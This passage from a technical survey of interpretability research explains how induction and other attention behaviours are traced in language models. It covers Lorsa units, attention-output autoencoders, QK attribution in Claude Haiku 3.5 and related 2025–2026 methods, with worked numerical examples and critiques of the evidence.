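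The weights of a joint dictionary can exaggerate how much the layers share. Jermyn and colleagues repeated their clustering with a two-layer value autoencoder, using the lengths of each feature's decoder slices as its head loadings, and again found a power law. Weight-based head attribution also uses these lengths. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders trained on eight layers at a time to test whether such lengths reflect what activates a feature.

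For each feature, they added up a measure of its dependence on each layer and divided by the largest value. The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 when they measured dependence by decoder length, but about 2 when they removed one layer's input at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed. Features that seemed to span almost every layer therefore depended mainly on one or two.

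The second figure roughly doubled for the same model when Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder's design and randomly hid layers during training, so even this measure depends on how the dictionary was built as well as on what the model does.

The same test would be easy to run on the autoencoder for layers 4 and 10. Removing one layer's values from its input would show whether a feature activates only with values from both layers. Testing for shared computation also requires changing the model itself. Researchers could delete the feature from what the heads move in layer 4, then in layer 10, then in both, and compare the effects on the model's predictions.

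### The verdict on attention-output autoencoders

Jermyn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on attention outputs, as Kissane and colleagues had, and likewise found the features broadly interpretable. They found induction features as well as succession features, which predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". These autoencoders are easier to train than multitoken transcoders because they can learn from one token position at a time, while the transcoders need whole texts.

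Jermyn and colleagues still generally prefer the transcoders. An attention-output feature can't be assigned to a fixed set of heads, because each head's contribution varies between texts. Its activations also show only where the heads write, while a transcoder feature shows both where information comes from and where it goes. Direct feature attribution partly makes up for this by identifying the source tokens, but only for one activation at a time. Neither kind of dictionary explains why the heads attend where they do.

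The lack of a fixed assignment can also be informative. By design, a transcoder gives each feature the same loadings in every text. If the model uses different heads for the same purpose in different texts, the transcoder must average over them or split the feature, whereas the heads' varying contributions to an attention-output feature would show the change directly.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried adding attention-output features to attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had built these graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and help predict MLP outputs in that layer and later ones. Each connection in these graphs combines all the routes between two features through the attention heads. Attention-output features show which layer and position the information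 passes through. But adding them helped less than the team had expected, because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess.

Three months later, the team used neither method for tracing attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that with both multitoken transcoders and attention-output autoencoders, errors build up from layer to layer until they dominate the graph. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer instead, and they redefined head loadings. For a source feature at position $s$ and a target feature at position $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

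$$a_s\, a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\bigr)\, A^{h}_{t,s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit. Because the activations and the attention weight come from one particular text, a head now gets credit for a single connection between two features in that text, and its share can change in the next one.

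## An induction unit shared by two heads: low-rank sparse attention in Pythia-160M

Anthropic's multitoken transcoders mix the attention patterns of a model's existing heads. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from He and colleagues, trains new patterns instead. It replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of very small heads, or units, in the hope that each will perform a single attention behaviour. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two of the model's original heads.

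### How Lorsa works

A unit reads one number from each token, the dot product of its value weights $w_v$ with the residual stream $x_s$ at that position. Its query and key weights give it an attention pattern $A$, and its activation at position $t$ is the weighted sum

$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

At each position, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ units with the largest activations. Each of these units adds $z_t$ times a fixed direction $w_o$ to the output. "Low-rank" refers to the unit's OV circuit, which moves a single number, while an original head in Pythia-160M can move 64. Training minimises the error between Lorsa's output and that of the real layer.

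Lorsa resembles a Top-k autoencoder trained on attention outputs, but differs from it in where the activations come from:

| | Attention-output autoencoder | Lorsa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What the heads wrote at position $t$ | The residual stream at every position up to $t$ |
| Attention patterns | The original heads' patterns, already applied | New patterns learned in training |
| Activation | $w_{\text{enc}} \cdot h_t + b_{\text{enc}}$ | $\sum_s A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$ |
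| Sparsity | Keep the $k$ largest | Keep the $K$ largest |
| Output | $\sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$ | Sum of $z_t\, w_o$ over the active units |
| Training target | Its own input | The attention layer's output |

Direct feature attribution splits an autoencoder feature's activation by both head and source token. Each Lorsa unit has one attention pattern, so its activation only has to be split by source token. This makes a behaviour spread over several heads easier to follow, provided a single pattern can represent it.

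He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, using text from a sample of 800 million tokens for each:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active on a token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each set | 64 | 128 |
| Weights in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
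| Weights in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each unit would have its own query and key weights and would match along one direction, just as it writes along one. But reconstruction became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original heads' 64. He and colleagues therefore kept all 64 dimensions and made groups of units share the weights, which takes no more parameters than giving each unit its own one-dimensional query and key. They suggest that induction may need many dimensions because an induction head has to match many different preceding tokens.

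### What the "you" unit does

He and colleagues labelled the parts of each unit with features from autoencoders trained on Lorsa's inputs and outputs. For the value and output weights, they looked for features with similar directions. For the queries and keys, they removed one feature at a time and measured how much the unit's attention pattern changed. The "you" unit has these parts:

| Part | Most closely related features |
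| --- | --- |
| What it reads | The current token is "you" or "your" |
| Query | The current token is X |
| Key | The previous token is X; the current token is "you" |
| What it writes | A feature that promotes "you" |

X stands for tokens that often come before "you", including "with", "thank" and "do". The unit also directly raises the logits of several versions of "you".

In the text "I want to thank you for coming and to thank", the query at the second "thank" matches the key at "you", which encodes the earlier "thank". Suppose the unit places 0.7 of its attention on "you" and 0.3 on the first token, and reads a value of 4 from "you" and 0.1 from the first token. Its activation is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.83. If that is among the 64 largest activations at this position, Lorsa adds 2.83 times the unit's output direction, which makes "you" more likely as the next token.

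The key differs from the textbook account of induction, in which the attended token's identity does not affect the match. Here, attention also depends on that token being "you". The original heads may do this too, as one induction head did in the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied. But Lorsa could also have learned it on its own. It is trained only to produce the correct output, so a unit can attend to "you" more readily than the original heads do if this reduces the error. The measurement also takes the largest change over a million tokens, so a feature could be listed because of a single unusual passage.

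The two original heads behind this unit are 5.0 and 5.7. He and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to induction by deleting its output and letting the effect reach the prediction only through the residual stream and MLP layers. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, far above any other head, while 5.7 scored only 0.62. They count both as induction heads, along with 4.6 (0.89), 9.0 (0.54) and 5.6 (0.48). They leave out head 2.6, which scored 0.60, so 5.7's score alone is fairly weak evidence that it does induction.

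The even split for "you" is surprising because one head matters more than six times as much as the other for induction overall. Head 5.7 may specialise in a few tokens, including "you". Or it may write as much as 5.0 along the unit's direction but affect the prediction less. Repeating the deletion test on texts where induction predicts "you" as the next token would help decide between these explanations.

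### Other induction units

Besides the unit for "you" and the one for last names, He and colleagues list several more induction units in Pythia-160M. They cover different kinds of cases:

- the token "ve", in layer 5
- abbreviations, in layer 7
- tokens that follow "and" or "with", in layer 9
- Italian text, in layer 9.

A language model wrote these labels, so they are only approximate. If they are right, some units depend on what the model copies, and others on the preceding word or the language.

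A unit for last names needs other units to specify which name comes next. Lorsa's units for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B show how this can work. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number:

- it is between 27 and 43
- its last digit is 4, 5 or 6
- its last digit is 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 fits all three. Induction units could identify a last name in a similar way.

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a new type, which He and colleagues call subtoken induction heads. These work on characters instead of whole tokens. In their example, a text contains "Marion" as a single token and later has the token "M", and the unit predicts "arion". No token has repeated, so ordinary induction has nothing to match. The usual test on repeated random tokens would not reveal this behaviour, because both copies have the same token boundaries.

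### How many units span several heads

To match units to original heads, He and colleagues used oblique projection. At each token, they expressed each original head's output as a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The weight on a unit is the head's contribution to that unit. Since the units' outputs add up to nearly the same total as the original heads' outputs, the heads' contributions to each unit add up to about 1.

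Suppose that two units write $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and that two heads write $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both pairs add up to $(3, 1)$. The first head's output is half of the first unit's output plus all of the second unit's, and the second head's output is the other half of the first unit's. The two heads therefore contribute equally to the first unit. Projecting each head's output onto the first unit's direction would instead give 100% and 50%, because the second unit points partly the same way.

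After averaging over more than a million tokens, they counted how many heads it takes for the contributions to a unit to exceed 90%:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
| --- | --- |
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The paper's main text cites this analysis for the claim that about 25% of units span several heads, but the analysis gives about half. The 25% could be the share of units that need exactly two heads, or the share that need three or more, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

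Both figures depend heavily on the 90% cut-off. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 1% from each of the other 11 would count as spread over three heads. A lower cut-off would give a lower estimate, and the distribution of the largest share across units would be more informative than any single cut-off. Averaging over tokens can also make a unit look more widely shared than it is, as with attention-output features.

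### Interpretability compared with autoencoders

He and colleagues tested whether Lorsa's units are as easy to interpret as the features of autoencoders of the same size. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as the judge:

1. GPT-4o saw eight passages that strongly activated a unit or feature and wrote a short explanation of it.
2. It then used the explanation to predict the activations in four strongly activating passages and four random ones.
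3. The score measured how well those predictions matched the real activations.

In a second version of the test, GPT-4o had to explain and predict how much each source token contributed. Running both versions on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M gave 24 comparisons, each between about 100 units and 100 features. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

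If there were no real differences, about one comparison in 24 would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so some layers probably do differ, but not consistently in one direction. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two methods are comparable. Both methods scored lower in deeper layers, either because the units there have more roles or because GPT-4o is worse at recognising patterns that depend on distant text.

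Lorsa reconstructs the layer's output less accurately than an autoencoder. He and colleagues expected this, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa must compute it from the layer's input. Lorsa also has to learn where to attend. Matching an autoencoder's interpretability on a harder task is a good result, but the scores measure only whether GPT-4o can predict a unit's activity.

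### Does an even split mean superposition?

He and colleagues treat units that span several heads as evidence of attention superposition, but the "you" unit could equally well reflect simple redundancy.

Suppose that heads 5.0 and 5.7 did exactly the same thing, copying whatever token followed a match. Like an autoencoder, Lorsa would split this single operation into many units, for "you", "ve" and other tokens, each drawing equally on both heads. The two heads would then appear to share hundreds of behaviours when they shared only one.

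This concern is practical as well as theoretical, because the 64 units in each group share query and key weights and so attend to the same places. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an original head, apart from the sparsity. They still treat the units as separate because those in a group often have related but distinct functions. But one would also expect such functions if a single induction head had been cut into slices by token. In some groups the units have no clear connection, and their shared attention pattern may be a compromise that suits none of them perfectly.

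The splits of the other induction units would help show whether heads 5.0 and 5.7 copy different things. If every unit drew equally on both heads, a single copying operation in two redundant heads would explain the splits. If "you" drew on both heads but last names drew mostly on one, the heads would differ in what they copy. The large gap between the heads' overall induction scores favours the second possibility, since equal splits everywhere should give them similar scores. This specialisation would be quite different from the division between short and long prefixes in GPT-2 Small.

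One of He and colleagues' control experiments also bears on how much the heads' attention patterns need to be combined. They compared three ways of setting Lorsa's query and key weights:

| Query and key weights | Variance unexplained |
| --- | --- |
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and fixed | 12.4% |

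They conclude from the last row that Lorsa learns something the original weights do not contain. But fixing the weights, which forces every unit to use the pattern of one original head, increased the error by only about a tenth. A larger increase would be likely if many behaviours depended on mixing quite different patterns. The heads that share a unit may therefore often attend to much the same places, which again suggests redundancy. This result is hard to compare with Anthropic's one-head restriction, because that experiment held the error constant and this one held the number of active units constant.

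### Missing units and shared errors

Most Lorsa units never activate, and neither do most features in He and colleagues' attention-output autoencoders. The estimates of how many units span several heads must therefore describe only a minority of the 6,000 units in each layer. With more working units, a behaviour that now appears to span two heads might split into two behaviours, each belonging to one head.

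Wang and colleagues later applied their remedy for dead autoencoder features to Lorsa. They divided the units into as many groups as there are original heads, initialized each group in the directions that its head mainly reads and writes, and copied that head's query and key weights. This sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved reconstruction. However, units initialized from one head may also end up closer to that head, so repeating the count on these units could give a lower estimate because of the initialization rather than the model.

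He and colleagues found that the errors of Lorsa and the autoencoders were correlated across layers and across individual tokens, and they also report a correlation in the direction of the errors. They suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or parts of the output that are not sparse. These shared errors matter because He and colleagues cite autoencoder features that span several heads as separate support for superposition. Both methods assume that a few one-dimensional parts make up each output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Both could also miss a behaviour that relied on weak activity in many heads at once.

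### From single units to circuits

The keys of the "you" unit depend on features for the previous token, which an earlier head must have written. A full account would identify the earlier units that supply this information. In their early attempts, He et al. did not find such composition, in which one unit's output feeds another's queries or keys.

They did recover the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer after replacing its attention layers with Lorsa and its MLP layers with transcoders, but the model was too limited for them to find more interesting circuits. The method can therefore represent composition between units, and the earlier failure may have happened because a larger model is harder to search.

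The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since extended this approach. According to *Llamascopium*, its software page, the group introduced "complete replacement models" in February 2026. These use Lorsa for every attention layer and transcoders for every MLP layer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an online tool that draws graphs of such a replacement for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The replacement's Lorsa layers have about 16,000 units, of which 64 are active on a token.

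For each unit in a graph, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to that unit's attention, both individually and in pairs. For an induction unit, this could show which repeated token produced the match, and whether the identity of the token to copy also mattered. But these features are behind Lorsa's learned attention pattern, and the original heads may use different ones.

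## Why an induction head attends where it does: Claude Haiku 3.5

Direct feature attribution can trace a head's output back to a source token, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. It therefore leaves out the central step of induction, matching, which the QK circuit does. Two heads could copy a line break in the same way after making quite different matches.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

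Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream $x$, so a head's attention score for the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights (a constant scale is left out here). If a sparse autoencoder has split the residual stream into features, the product multiplies out:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\,\bigl(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\bigr) + \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

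Liu and Deng derive the same sum and separate the bracket, which depends only on the weights, from the activations $f_i$ and $f_j$, which change with the text. Kamath and colleagues call the method QK attribution. Kissane's group had already used a version of it for the "and" features in GPT-2 Small. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, so researchers usually sort them by size and interpret the largest.

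One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contributed to the attention on "Sue", and the table shows how they combine. The activations are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented:

| | Key: the previous token is "Mary" (3) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
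| Query: the current token is "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

The score for "Sue" is 7. Suppose the first "Mary" also activates the key feature for an aunt's name, with strength 2. This "Mary" follows "Aunt" rather than another "Mary", so its score is 4. Attention is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so "Sue" gets about 20 times ($e^3$) as much attention as "Mary". That difference comes entirely from the induction pair, even though the other pair contributes more to the score for "Sue". The largest term at a position therefore doesn't always explain why the head prefers that position to another.

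In the real model, too, Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the off-diagonal pairs, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons and adds up the results. They call even this description a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the constant term on the query side also interacts with features for names, which makes these heads generally tend to attend to names.

### "Aunt Sally"

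The main induction example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier attribution graph for this prompt had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but did not show why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

A small set of heads carried this connection. Their scores favored names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. As with Lorsa's "you" unit, the match depends partly on which token would be copied, but here the attention patterns are those of the original heads.

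To test the explanation, the researchers chose the heads that contributed most to the connection, between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They then scaled down the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good causal evidence, though only for one prompt.

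Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Some induction heads may therefore act as backups for others on this prompt.

The induction heads also need the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally". Another group of heads supplies it by turning an "Aunt" feature at the "Aunt" token into a "last token was Aunt" feature at the "Sally" token. These previous-token heads rely on more than position. Most of their attention score came from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of their analysis. They expect it to matter when a text contains several names with titles, since "Sally"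 should then attend to the nearest title.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into simple components, describes a query component and a key component that interact most strongly over short distances. Both have their largest weights in the model's main previous-token head, but the paper considers whether they also produce previous-token behaviour in other heads. If they do, even the first step of induction may be spread over several heads.

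### A head that matches rhymes

Matching on names of aunts is looser than matching on the word "Aunt". Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, their tool for browsing a head's attention patterns and feature pairs, to find much looser matches. In Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely, which Luger and colleagues call fuzzy induction.

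The clearest example is a head that responds to rhyme. In a poem that strongly activates it, the head does some ordinary induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". But it attends most strongly from "gleam", a word that has not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

Luger and colleagues split this attention score into feature pairs, and split what the head writes in a similar way. The leading features follow the same template as literal induction:

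| | Literal induction | The poetry head at "gleam" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query feature | The current token is X | An "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | The previous token is X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
| What the head reads | The current token is Y | The current token is a line break |
| What the head writes | Y comes next | A line break comes next |

Only the first two rows differ in kind. Once the head has attended to the line break, it copies the break just as a literal induction head would, which helps the model end the line after "gleam".

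The features of the head's output could not show whether the head had matched a rhyme or a repeated word. An attention-output autoencoder might learn a feature for "a line break is next by induction", and direct feature attribution would correctly trace it to an earlier line break in either case. Two heads could therefore look redundant because they share output features and source tokens, even though one responds to repeated words and the other to rhymes.

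### What counts as a match

The short-prefix and long-prefix heads in GPT-2 Small differ in how much of the text has to match. The poetry head suggests that heads can also differ in what counts as a match. Luger and colleagues found other heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match:

- words with the same meaning in different languages
- antonyms
- kinship terms, such as "aunt" and "uncle"
- the first item of one list with the first item of another.

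*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a similar division between token induction heads, which copy text word for word, and concept induction heads, which help with translation and looser copying. The two kinds work in parallel when a model copies meaningful text. A random string has no meaning to copy, so only the token heads should be useful there.

Heads can also differ in where they attend when several earlier tokens match equally well. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the token after the most recent match, while others prefer the token after the first. Some also use the tokens before each match to choose between matches, as a long-prefix head does.

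The induction score misses much of this variety. HeadVis computes it on ordinary text instead of random tokens, but still counts only exact repetitions, so the score does not track fuzzy induction. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in the public version of HeadVis. Its example search finds an induction head by ranking heads on this score, which could place a head that matched only rhymes near the bottom.

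### Other ways to split queries and keys

QK attribution depends on a dictionary of features, and whatever the dictionary misses ends up in the error terms. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by working directly with a head's queries, keys or weights.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a property they think a head matches on. They collect query–key pairs where the property matches and pairs where it does not, keeping other properties the same. They average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows which directions the head uses for that match.

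One of their tasks is related to induction, although they did not study induction heads. The text lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about where one of them is, so the repeated object identifies the box. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads used two or three dimensions to match the object's place in the list, and usually nine or ten to match its identity. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. Like the "Mary Sue" heads, these heads add up more than one kind of match. With this method, researchers must know which properties to test, so they could easily miss a head that matched rhymes.

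Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, need no such guess. They split $W_{QK}$ into its singular vectors, which come in pairs of one query direction and one key direction:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

They proved that training aligns these directions with the features a head matches on, under certain assumptions about how features are arranged. If this also holds in real models, a few terms should account for most of a score. They tested this on indirect object identification, the task with two names, using Pythia-160M heads, including three induction heads (4.6, 4.11 and 5.0). For each head, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then counted the fewest terms that add up to at least this difference. It typically took one to four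 of the 64 terms. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this sparsity, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it.

The count can be too low because it ignores negative terms. If three terms contribute 5, 1 and −3, the first alone exceeds the total of 3, so the count is one even though the third term cancels much of the first. The result also applies to only one match at a time. Lorsa's units needed many query and key dimensions, which is consistent with this result if each match uses a few directions and different tokens use different ones.

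Cao and colleagues tested a match between a query component and a key component in GPT-2 Small by changing the weights. In their decomposition of induction head 5.5, the query component is for names and the key component is for tokens that follow a name. Editing these components removed the head's induction pattern, so the head depended on them in the text studied.

### Training a model to attend less

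Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues gave every attention weight a gate that either keeps it or sets it to zero. They continued training the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29.

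They tested copying by having the model predict the last letter of a repeating string. They ranked the heads by their effect on the answer and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed only nine. These nine heads also had cleaner induction patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. OLMo-7B showed a similar reduction on a longer string.

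GPT-2 can therefore learn to copy this string with far fewer heads, while its predictions elsewhere get only slightly worse. This suggests the original model was considerably redundant, but doesn't show that the 61 heads do the same thing. Training also reorganised the model, and on two other tasks only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after.

A useful side effect of the gates is that a head with nothing to match can close them all and write nothing, instead of attending to the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero from layer 5 onwards.

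### From single examples to general rules

QK attribution explains the score for one pair of positions, but attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that they would miss this priority rule because they study one pair of tokens at a time.

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) found this kind of competition in GPT-2 Small. One feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature's activation. The paper confirmed the general effect in the first layer by inserting distracting words into texts that activated a feature. Inserting more copies weakened the activation further.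 Examples that strongly activate a feature would rarely reveal this effect, since they usually lack the distracting word.

An explanation that is correct for several examples may not hold for all inputs. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head linked the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the feature pairs had indicated a cut-off.

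Changing the text in this way can also confirm an explanation. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia. The leading feature pair linked Ivory Coast to a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had written at the "a". The head seemed to respond to a country that did not fit the rest of the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as this explanation predicts.

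Luger and colleagues report no such test for the poetry head. "Gleam" and "dream" share both a sound and a spelling, so we can't tell from this example whether the head matches sound or spelling. Replacing "dream" with "theme" would keep the rhyme but change the spelling, and replacing it with "bread" would keep the "ea" but change the sound.
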